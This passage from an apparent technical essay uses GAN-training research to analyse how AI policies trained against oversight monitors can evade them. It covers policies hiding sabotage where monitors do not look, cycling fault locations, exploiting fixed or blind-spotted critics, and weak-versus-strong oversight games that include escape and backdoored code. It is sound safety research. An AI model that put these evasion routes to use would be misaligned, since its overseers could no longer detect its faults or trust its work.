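where f may be any function with a slope of at most 1. In a Wasserstein GAN the overseer is f, usually known as the critic. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, but the score can't change faster than the sample does. In the example, the best critic's score falls steadily from the real segment to the generated one, so its slope is 1 all the way along.

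Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic to its optimum because its gradient becomes more reliable with training, while an ordinary discriminator's gradient vanishes. They showed this with two normal distributions. The ordinary discriminator soon separated them and its output became flat, while the critic's output became a nearly straight line with a usable slope everywhere.

This depends on enforcing the slope limit. Arjovsky and colleagues did so by clipping every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each step, a method they called "clearly terrible". The critic takes a long time to train if the clipping range is too wide, and gradients vanish as they pass through the layers if it is too narrow.

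The gradient penalty, which can also damp cycling, replaced clipping in many later systems. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) describes a version that applies the penalty at points on the lines between real and generated samples, so it controls the slope only near those points. Spectral normalisation instead divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. No layer can then stretch distances, so neither can the whole network, provided the functions between the layers don't either. This limits the slope everywhere, but the actual slope may be well below the limit.

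A slope limit can make sabotage harder for the overseer to detect. Changing one character can turn a correct program into a sabotaged one, and if the critic measures distance by the number of characters changed, it must give both programs almost the same score. A threshold could in principle still separate them, but a small error in the critic would hide the difference. The method works well only with a distance measure that treats harmful changes as large, and there is no obvious one for code.

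### When every answer gets the same reward

A language model's output is a sequence of separate tokens, so developers normally can't pass a gradient from the overseer back through the text. They use reinforcement learning, which compares the rewards of answers the policy has already written. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Answer i gets a reward Rᵢ and an advantage

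Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in eight is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the advantage formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the policy learns nothing from these answers.

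Suppose the overseer accepts each answer independently with probability p. A group of G answers then gives no signal with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, the share wasted because every answer gets the same verdict is under 1% when the overseer accepts half the answers, 43% when it accepts one in ten, and 92% when it accepts one in a hundred. An overseer that accepts 99 in a hundred wastes as many groups as one that accepts one in a hundred.

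Such groups can still change the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studied 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had solved in either all 512 attempts or none. The advantages vanished, and the pull towards the reference model dominated the updates. A policy that the overseer always rejects would therefore tend to drift back towards where it started.

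An overseer is too strong for the policy to learn from when it rejects everything the policy can currently produce. A very accurate monitor doesn't necessarily do this. If the policy sabotages one answer in eight and the monitor catches exactly that one, the training signal is as clear as it can be. Rejecting everything is likely for a discriminator that compares the policy's writing with human writing, since even excellent answers may be recognisably a model's. It is less likely for a monitor that looks only for sabotage, because honest work passes however good the monitor is. In red-teaming, the problem can affect either side. If every attack succeeds, the defender has no successful responses to learn from, and if every attack fails, the red-team model has no successful attacks to learn from.

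Learning can also be slow when rewards are close but not identical. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy, or how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly, from its reward variance, or how far apart it scores the answers that the policy is likely to give. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as large. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also proved that the policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from an almost completely inaccurate one.

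To test this, they used a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several other reward models. One of these ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models that ranked about 60% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models also beat training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. That advantage may not last, because with long enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and could fall through reward hacking.

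Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger policy's answers. An unchanged overseer can therefore stop giving a useful signal as the policy improves.

### Putting differences back

The most direct remedy is a graded score. If a monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 100, training can reward an answer that scores 90 over one that scores 95, even if the monitor would flag both. Partial credit for a program that passes some of its tests works similarly. However, the policy may lower its suspicion score by hiding a fault more carefully.

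Adding a second reward can restore a signal when the first is constant, but the second then controls the update even if its weight is small. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines a reward for accuracy, with weight δ, and a reward for diversity, with weight 1 − δ. When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the accuracy reward is constant, and the variance that remains is (1 − δ)² times the variance of the diversity reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the factor 1 − δ cancels, and diversity determines the whole update for that group even if it counts for only 1% of the reward. Likewise, if developers add a small reward for writing style to a monitor's verdict, style will determine the update whenever the monitor rejects every answer in a group.

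Other methods add artificial members to the group. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge emotional content, adds the correct answer to any group in which every answer is wrong. This only works when the correct answer is known, which is often not the case in oversight. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds virtual rewards instead, and reports 58% to 63% fewer groups without a signal, along with better accuracy on maths problems.

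*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial failures to groups in which every answer is correct. With eight correct answers, adding one failure gives each correct answer an advantage of about 0.33, and adding eight gives each about 0.97. But a larger advantage did not mean better performance. All eight correct answers still get the same advantage, so the method makes them all more likely without showing which is best.

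A curriculum avoids the problem by choosing tasks on which the policy sometimes succeeds. Before the policy writes any answers, *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts whose outcome is uncertain. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two alternatives. DAPO replaces groups of answers that all received the same reward with new samples, and GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. These methods save computation, but they don't teach the policy anything about tasks on which it always fails. They also concentrate training where the overseer's verdicts vary, and some of that variation may come from the overseer's mistakes.

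### Populations that stop competing

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into the same problem years before GANs and named it disengagement. In competitive coevolution, two populations of candidate solutions evolve against each other, and each individual's chance of reproducing depends on how many opponents it beats. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all the individuals within each population have equal scores. Selection then can't favor any individual over another, and both populations drift at random.

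Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied this question in a simple game. Individuals are strings of 100 bits, all 0 at the start, and the string with more 1s wins. 25 "hosts" play the role of the policy and 25 "parasites" play the overseer, and each individual faces five random opponents per generation. A mutated bit becomes a 1 half the time in hosts and three quarters of the time in parasites, so the parasites improve more easily.

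In a typical run with ordinary rewards, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations. Without selection, the hosts fell back to about 50 ones and the parasites to about 75, the levels that mutation alone would produce. In his thesis, *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) compared this with hosts that faced random opponents. Most of those opponents were too strong or too weak to separate better hosts from worse ones, but the hosts still reached about 60 ones, so an opponent that always wins can be worse than a random one.

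The remedy was to reward parasites for winning only some of their contests. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score. Its fitness is

F = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

which is highest at x = λ. With λ = 1, winning more is always better. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has only 0.89. With λ = 0.5 the best one has 0. At λ = 0.75, the populations in the typical run stayed engaged throughout.

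Weakening the opponents didn't help once the populations had disengaged. Cartlidge forced them to disengage at the start of 30 runs, and the time they took to re-engage was the same for every λ, because it depended only on chance. Weaker opponents also led to worse hosts when disengagement was unlikely. A single population playing against itself, which could hardly disengage, reached an average of 99.1 ones with λ = 1, 94.8 with 0.75 and 75.1 with 0.5.

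In a second game, parasites could test hosts in either of two opposite ways, and hosts had to match the parasites' bits. Against full-strength parasites, the hosts kept cycling between specialising in one test and specialising in the other. Against weaker parasites (λ = 0.5), they became generalists that could pass either test some of the time. This suggests that a weaker overseer may sometimes reduce cycling as well as disengagement, though Cartlidge and Bullock built the game to show these effects.

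Cartlidge also considered rewarding parasites directly for the spread of scores they cause among the hosts, which is close to what Razin and colleagues call reward variance. This reward often behaves like the formula with λ, but he preferred the formula because it usually takes less computation and is easier to adjust. The best λ changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically.

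Recent experiments with neural networks control the overseer's training instead. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell a language model's correct answers from human ones. After 20 warm-up steps, the discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below a set threshold. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to play chords, and likewise pauses the discriminator's training when it overpowers the model, resuming once the model has caught up. Developers can also handicap a dominant critic in other ways, such as limiting how many words it may use.

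Holding the overseer back too much causes the opposite failure, where it is too weak for the policy to learn from. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), taking only one discriminator step per policy step can leave the discriminator under-trained, so its rewards are noisy and the policy can exploit them. The paper's method instead takes several discriminator steps, replays old examples and caps the size of the rewards. An accuracy threshold can keep the overseer from overpowering the policy, but it doesn't show whether an overseer with moderate accuracy still catches the faults that matter.

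### A separate overseer for evaluation

A deployed monitor has to separate bad outputs from good ones, but it can give all the bad ones the same score. An overseer used for training must also give different scores to the outputs the policy currently produces. Razin and colleagues illustrate the difference with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, because only the ranking matters, but a policy trained with the same reward model can still learn slowly.

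Developers can sometimes meet both demands with one overseer by changing how its scores become rewards. Raw scores of −10 and −6 correspond to probabilities of 0.000045 and 0.0025, which are almost the same compared with a probability of 0.5. Using the raw scores as rewards keeps the same ranking but leaves a clear gap between the two answers. This helps only if a higher score among rejected answers means a better answer. A detector trained only to separate good answers from bad ones may rank the bad ones by irrelevant details.

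Developers can train the policy against a moderate overseer and keep a stronger one for evaluation only. The policy then gets a signal it can learn from, and because it never trains on the stronger overseer's verdicts, training doesn't directly push it to exploit that overseer's errors.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) shows why a separate check is useful. In three runs, a generator trained against a critic that learned to distinguish the generator's output from real market data. On separate data, the generator's results improved by 16% to 22% over a reference model in the first 15 to 20 steps. Then it began to exploit the critic, and by step 50 one run was 25% worse than the reference and the other two had lost nearly all their gains. The separate check showed the turning point in all three runs.

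The critic's ability to tell real from generated data fell to chance around the time the generator was best, then recovered as the generator got worse. A developer who took high critic accuracy as a sign of success might have preferred the later, worse generator.

The separate check stays independent only if developers use it sparingly. In the same experiment, the average improvement was 19.4% on the data used to choose the stopping point but 17.5% on data not used for that choice. Choosing among a few checkpoints therefore caused only a small loss. But if developers retrained repeatedly until the stronger overseer approved, they would in effect be training the policy against it.

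The stronger overseer also needs to keep up with the policy. It can keep training on the policy's latest outputs, as long as its verdicts don't enter the policy's reward. This brings it closer to its best response without depriving the policy of a learning signal. The drawback is that faults only the stronger overseer can detect remain in the policy, and may become more common if the moderate overseer rewards them. Training against the moderate overseer therefore makes most sense while the stronger one rejects nearly all of the policy's answers. Once some answers pass, there is much less reason to train against the moderate overseer, but developers who switch to the stronger one would need a new overseer to hold back for evaluation.

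## What went wrong in practice when GANs were trained?

GANs are the best-documented case of two neural networks trained against each other. Over more than ten years, engineers ran into the cycling and vanishing gradients that theory describes, as well as failures that appeared only with very large models or very small data sets.

### A generator that hops between modes

Mode collapse is a failure in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample (modes) in the data. Suppose the data are handwritten digits, with all ten equally common, and the generator draws only perfect 3s. If a digit has probability p in the data and q under the generator, the ideal discriminator gives it a probability p/(p + q) of being real. A 3 therefore gets 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, and every other digit gets 1. The generator can now gain by switching entirely to 7s. The discriminator responds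 by lowering 7 to 0.09 and raising 3 back to 1, and the generator can then gain by switching back to 3s. The generator never learns to draw all ten digits, even though the discriminator reaches its best response every time.

Against a fixed discriminator, drawing only the highest-scoring digit is always at least as good for the generator as drawing a mixture, because its loss is an average over its samples. Variety helps only when the discriminator's response is taken into account. The generator is trained to minimize the payoff. If an ideal discriminator responds, the payoff is about −0.34 for a generator that draws one digit and −1.39 for one that draws all ten equally often.

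Cycling seems likely to carry over to oversight. A coding model might hide faults in error-handling code until the monitor learns to look there, move to configuration files, and return to error handling once the monitor has forgotten it. Replaying old outputs to the monitor should help. Lack of variety is less of a problem in itself, because a user normally needs only one good answer. It matters more for a red-team model, which may repeat one successful attack and leave the defender's other weaknesses untested.

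### BigGAN's late collapse

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) tested the effect of making GANs much larger in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Their system, BigGAN, had two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and trained on eight times as many images per step. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it improved the best FID (lower is better) from 18.65 to 7.4.

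But training eventually collapsed, with image quality falling from its peak to its lowest level within a few hundred steps. The smaller starting system had run for a million steps without collapsing. With larger batches, training collapsed after 732,000 steps, and when the networks were also made wider, it collapsed after about 295,000. Further changes improved the images again but brought the collapse forward to about 165,000 steps.

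Brock and colleagues monitored the weights, gradients and losses for warning signs of collapse. The most informative statistics were the three largest singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input. In a few generator layers, usually the first, these values grew throughout training and exploded when it collapsed, but no particular value reliably indicated that collapse was near. Forcing the values to stay small did not prevent collapse, which suggests that their growth was a symptom and not the main cause.

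They also resumed training from models saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse, changing one setting each time. Collapse was immediate when they lowered the discriminator's learning rate. Lowering the generator's learning rate delayed collapse, sometimes by more than 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse. They also tried freezing one network and training only the other. The discriminator remained stable when the generator was frozen, but the generator collapsed immediately when the discriminator was frozen, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

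BigGAN's discriminator had four times the generator's learning rate and took two steps for each generator step. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator has to stay close to its best response to the generator, but that favouring it in training is not enough to prevent collapse.

A gradient penalty on real images prevented sudden collapse but lowered the Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to classify. The score fell by 45% at the recommended penalty strength of 10, and by 20% at strength 1, the weakest setting that avoided sudden collapse. Other constraints on the discriminator involved a similar tradeoff. Brock and colleagues got better images by constraining the discriminator less, letting training collapse eventually, and using a model saved before the collapse. More data also seemed to help. On 292 million images, more than 200 times as many as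 in the ImageNet training set, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps.

BigGAN was also Gwern Branwen's example, in the 2022 forum exchange, of a GAN that might have overcome mode collapse. The evidence mostly supports this, but some of Brock and colleagues' models produced only one or two different images for certain classes, while the other classes looked normal. None of their final models appeared to have this problem.

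The test with the frozen discriminator resembles training a policy against a fixed monitor or reward model. The policy should also learn to exploit the fixed model, though probably more slowly. A generator follows the discriminator's exact gradient for every pixel, while a language model learns only from the scores of its own answers, and a penalty usually keeps it close to a reference model. Saving models often is sensible in both settings. But collapsed images are obviously bad, while a policy that has learned to fool its monitor may still produce work that looks good, so developers may not know which saved version to restore.

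### Discriminators that memorise

Brock and colleagues also tested BigGAN's discriminators on real photographs held out of training. The discriminators correctly classified over 98% of ImageNet's training images but only 50% to 55% of its validation images, which is no better than guessing. They had memorised the training set. Brock and colleagues did not consider this a defect, because a discriminator is meant to give the generator information about the training images, and the generator did not seem to be copying them.

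That defence doesn't work for a monitor, because a deployed monitor has to judge new outputs, whereas engineers can discard a discriminator once they have a good generator. BigGAN's discriminators provided a useful training signal but were useless as detectors when applied to new images.

With less data, memorising harms the generator too. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began the same way, but the images eventually started to get worse, and this happened sooner with fewer photographs. The discriminator's scores for training photographs and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, while its scores for held-out photographs moved towards those for generated images. By then the discriminator was relying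 on a few features, so the generator could produce images that were nonsense in every other respect.

One of their measures of overfitting is

r = (mean score of training images − mean score of held-out images) / (mean score of training images − mean score of generated images)

This measure is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out photographs like the ones it trained on, and 1 if it scores them like generated images. In practice, Karras and colleagues preferred to track the share of training images with a positive score, which requires no held-out images, and aimed to keep it at 80%.

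Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation, randomly flips, rotates, shifts or recolours both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. Each change happens with probability p, which rises when the measure shows too much overfitting and falls when it shows too little.

The generator might learn to produce altered images, but only if the alterations hide what the originals looked like. If every image is rotated at random by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, all four orientations are equally common and the generator can't learn which one is right. If only 80% of images are given a random rotation, 40% end up upright and 20% in each of the other orientations, so the generator has to produce upright faces to match those proportions. In the experiments, the generator was unlikely to learn the alterations when p, the probability of applying them, was below 0.8.

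On 1,336 faces from works of art, augmentation cut FID from 57.3 to 18.2. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs, it helped lower the record FID from 5.59 to 2.42. Making the discriminator smaller did not prevent overfitting and generally made the images worse. With 140,000 training images, however, every kind of augmentation did harm.

Overfitting is likely to be a serious problem in oversight, because confirmed examples of dangerous misbehaviour are rare. Developers can hold some examples back and compute a similar ratio for a monitor. They can also augment code, for instance by renaming variables. Leaks are a risk here too. If developers always strip out the comments before the monitor reads the code, the policy can put anything in them.

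### Stable points that are not equilibria

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) studied the parameters that GAN training reaches. They trained GANs with the −log D loss and with WGAN-GP on a mixture of two normal distributions, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They then computed how the generator's and discriminator's gradients change near the best-performing parameters.

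Most of these end points were stable, and the gradients had a rotating component in every case, so the models tend to spiral toward them. This is good evidence that the circling in the xy and Dirac-GAN examples also occurs in real networks.

Berard and colleagues then looked at each model separately. In every case, the generator could have lowered its loss by moving in some direction while the discriminator stayed fixed. So these points were not local Nash equilibria, yet the generators scored well. Like the origin in −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, such a point can be stable as long as the discriminator keeps responding. This may be why BigGAN's generator collapsed as soon as its discriminator stopped learning, although Brock and colleagues did not measure this.

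With the −log D loss on CIFAR-10, a small change could also have improved the discriminator, so that pair was not a local minimax point either. Developers of oversight can therefore get a good policy without a Nash equilibrium, but good outputs are not evidence that the overseer has reached its best response.

### A new loss or more tuning

Researchers responded to these failures with many new losses. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), using nearly the same networks throughout. For each loss on each dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of learning rate and other settings, then retrained the best combination 50 times. Repeating the work would take almost seven years on one graphics processor.

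No loss was best on every dataset. WGAN-GP had the lowest FID of the seven losses on celebrity faces (30.0, compared with 55.0 for the −log D loss) but the highest on handwritten digits (20.3, compared with 6.8). The differences were not statistically significant with little tuning, and with enough tuning a loss that had looked worse could overtake one that had looked better. Lucic and colleagues used one fairly small network design and warned that larger networks might show bigger differences.

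Experiments on oversight can go wrong in the same way if researchers tune a new method more carefully than the baseline. Tuning is also riskier in these experiments, because developers who picked the run with the best score from its own overseer would tend to pick the policy that fooled its overseer most. Lucic and colleagues avoided this problem by using FID to pick the best of 100 runs, since FID compares generated images with real ones and doesn't involve the discriminator.

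### The R3GAN baseline

Lucic and colleagues scored each run at its best point, which hides much of the instability. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) asked which ingredients prevent training from failing. Their system, R3GAN, combines two older ideas.

One is a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator compares a real image with a generated one. If s is the discriminator's raw score, the payoff is

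f = E[−log(1 + e^(s(generated) − s(real)))]

The relativistic loss compares the discriminator's scores for a real image and a generated one. The discriminator tries to score the real image higher, and the generator tries to close or reverse the gap. With the usual loss, the generator only has to get its images past a single dividing line between real and generated, and those images can all be nearly the same. The relativistic loss in effect draws a dividing line near each real image, so the generator can't succeed by copying only one kind of image.

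The other is a gradient penalty with a target slope of 0, applied at both real and generated images. To test each ingredient, Huang and colleagues used images that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many the generator could produce:

| Loss | Penalty at real images only | Penalties at real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classic GAN | Training diverged | 693 |
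| Relativistic | Training diverged | 1,000 |

With only one penalty, training diverged even with the relativistic loss, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't stop it. Adding the second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss then recovered the missing combinations.

The theory had not predicted this. The proof of local convergence requires only one of the two penalties, but it holds only near the solution, and training starts far away. A discriminator with a penalty only at real images can memorise those images and remain very steep elsewhere. In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient at generated images exploded.

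Next they removed the many special tricks from StyleGAN2, which raised its FID on faces from 7.5 to 12.5. The new loss lowered this only to 11.7, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.0. The loss therefore did little for image quality directly, and mainly helped by making training stable enough for them to improve the networks. After full training and tuning, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. So the gradient penalty doesn't seem to always reduce image quality as much as it did in BigGAN, though R3GAN and BigGAN differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

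Later papers use parts of this recipe. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses the relativistic loss with both penalties, and *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) applies both penalties at every step. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a relativistic loss for sound. It also uses a frozen model to check whether the audio matches the prompt, which helps prevent mode collapse.

GANs are still difficult to scale. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) used the relativistic loss with approximate versions of both penalties and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, a record for generators that produce an image in one step. But when they enlarged the networks without changing the settings, training often diverged. A wider network's output changes more per step at the same learning rate, so they halved the rate whenever they doubled the width. The same problem should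 arise in oversight, where learning rates that work for a small policy and monitor may fail for large ones.

The recipe may also be less useful outside images. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) adapts R3GAN to fill gaps in time series and reports no consistent gain over a competent simpler method. But the paper doesn't test a version without the discriminator, so the experiment can't show whether the discriminator helped or hurt.

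The penalties are hard to apply directly to oversight because text is not made of continuous values like pixels. But the table above suggests the more general rule of restraining the overseer's behaviour on the policy's outputs as well as on trusted examples. The relativistic loss would need a trusted answer for each task.

### A confident critic with a blind spot

A critic can keep scoring real images well above generated ones after it has stopped helping the generator improve. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step image generator against a critic that takes features from a frozen vision model as input. A random transformation mixes these features before they reach the critic, and in the standard design it stays the same throughout training. The images improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly got worse. Yet the critic's margin, the gap between its average scores for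 real and generated images, stayed high and almost constant.

Li and colleagues suspected that the generator was mainly correcting the flaws that this particular mixing made visible. When they replaced the mixing with a new random one, the margin dropped from about 5 to about 0. The drop alone is weak evidence, because a critic trained on one mixing would probably do badly on any other. More convincingly, they trained simple new classifiers to separate real from generated images and found that the classifiers had more difficulty with the original mixing than with a new one. The remaining flaws were hardest to see in the features that the critic had been using.

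Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Augmentation, including the adaptive method from Karras and colleagues, reached only 14.38, so ordinary overfitting was probably not the main cause. The critic also needed limits on its slope, because training collapsed with a plain Transformer that lacked them.

Of these failures, this may be the closest to what could happen in oversight. A monitor that reads only the policy's final answers could keep separating planted sabotage from honest work very confidently, while the policy's remaining faults were in steps the monitor never reads. Periodically changing what the monitor reads is a plausible remedy, but oversight would be weaker for a while after each change. In ROAD, the margin fell towards zero after every new mixing and took time to recover.

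### What real data provided

Even in ROAD, the critic always had correctly labelled images to learn from, so the next batch could correct its mistakes. An overseer often has no correct labels, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying lessons from GANs to it.

Suppose human reviewers approve one kind of sabotage 90% of the time because it looks like a harmless shortcut. An overseer that has learned to predict their verdicts as well as possible will rate this sabotage 90% likely to be acceptable. If reviewers approve honest work on the same task only 80% of the time, the policy earns more reward by sabotaging the task. Faster learning, optimistic updates and gradient penalties would only help the overseer reach this wrong answer more reliably.

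Real data also gave GAN engineers a way to notice failures. FID doesn't depend on the discriminator, so it could show that ROAD's images were getting worse while the critic's margin looked healthy. FID does have flaws, and Lucic and colleagues point out that a generator that simply stored the training images would get an excellent score.

Oversight is easier than GAN training in some other respects. A monitor can ignore harmless differences from human work, and the policy usually starts as a capable model, whereas most GAN generators start from random parameters. Developers can also create some ground truth by planting faults or choosing tasks with answers they can check. The lessons from GANs should apply best in those cases. They are a weaker guide to faults that people can't label reliably, because the discriminator had correct labels in all of these experiments.

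## Can faster training make up for a less capable overseer?

Even with correct labels, a discriminator can detect only the faults that its network is able to compute. So far, φ(x) has meant the policy's score against the best setting of one overseer's parameters. Let Φ(x) be the score against the best overseer of any kind, however large. An actual overseer y then falls short of the ideal by

Φ(x) − f(x, y) = [Φ(x) − φ(x)] + [φ(x) − f(x, y)]

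We can call the two brackets the capability gap and the training gap. A higher learning rate or extra training steps for the overseer can shrink the training gap. Faster training doesn't change the capability gap, because that gap depends on what the overseer's network can compute and what information it receives.

Suppose a program has two settings and is unsafe when exactly one of them is on. A simple monitor gives each setting a suspicion score, adds the scores and flags the program if the total passes a threshold. No choice of scores and threshold gets all four combinations right, so the monitor must either miss an unsafe combination or flag a safe one. If it misses an unsafe one, the policy can switch to that combination. A fast-learning monitor will soon catch it, but only by missing the other unsafe combination or flagging a safe one. A monitor that can consider both settings together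 can get all four right, even if it learns slowly.

### What a small discriminator misses

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how much a discriminator of limited size can miss. Take a target distribution, such as all photographs of faces, and a generator that has memorised m random examples from it and outputs nothing else. Leaving out factors that depend on how sharply the scores can change, no discriminator with p parameters can separate the two by more than ε once m is about

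(p/ε²) log(p/ε)

Here ε is the difference between the discriminator's average score on the target distribution and its average score on the memorised examples, with scores between 0 and 1. The result holds for almost every random choice of examples.

The proof works by counting discriminators. For any one discriminator, the chance that its average score on m random examples differs from its average on the whole distribution by more than ε falls exponentially with mε². The number of noticeably different discriminators grows exponentially with the number of parameters, p. Once mε² is large enough compared with p, every discriminator gives the memorised examples nearly the same average score as the whole distribution. Showing the discriminator more real photographs doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

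With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, which is more than most image collections contain. The theorem proves that this many examples are enough to fool the discriminator, but not that fewer would be. It therefore doesn't show that a large discriminator will overlook a generator that produces only a few faces.

Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of generators, about as many as the number of examples above, can keep every discriminator of size p close to chance, whatever the target distribution is. The discriminator's best response is then to output 1/2 for every sample, as it would against a perfect generator, even though the mixture may be far from the target. They add that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, the samples may still look realistic to people. That may be good enough for pictures, but sabotaged code does harm even if nobody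 can see the sabotage.

Making the discriminator larger may not be enough either. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a common cryptographic assumption, some small generators produce output that is far from the target but that no discriminator of polynomial size with a limited slope can tell apart from it. The assumption is that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, meaning a function that stretches a short random input into a longer output that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The paper does not show that training would find one of these GAN generators.

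### Weaker models against stronger ones

For language models, most of the evidence comes from contests between models of different strength. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set 14 models against one another in four games. One side, the Guard, is the overseer, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight. Each model has a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

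P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini should win about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They used the Chatbot Arena rating as a rough measure of general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
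|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret enemy | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after three rounds | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must flag a program that fails on one secret input | Helps the attacker much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Helps the monitor but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

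The debate figure of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time, even though it looks much better than the other figures.

The success rates are estimates for nested oversight, not results of games played at that gap. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini 76% of the time, each point of general ability adds one game point for either side, and the target is 500 points stronger than the first Guard. Overseeing the target directly succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With two in between, the overall success rate drops to 16% because more steps can fail. The estimates in the table use the best number of steps for each game.

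These estimates rest on strong assumptions, including that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines stay straight. The general ratings of the 14 models, all available in early 2025, ran only from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. Some of the games also measure something other than deception. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

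Engels and colleagues prompted the models to play their roles and did not train them. Training a Guard for its role would presumably raise its game rating without changing its general ability. If training added 200 points to a Guard that was 400 behind, its chance of winning would rise from 9% to 24%. The benefit depends on how many points training can add, which these experiments didn't measure.

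### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A weak overseer may do better with help from a stronger model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

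| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge does its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

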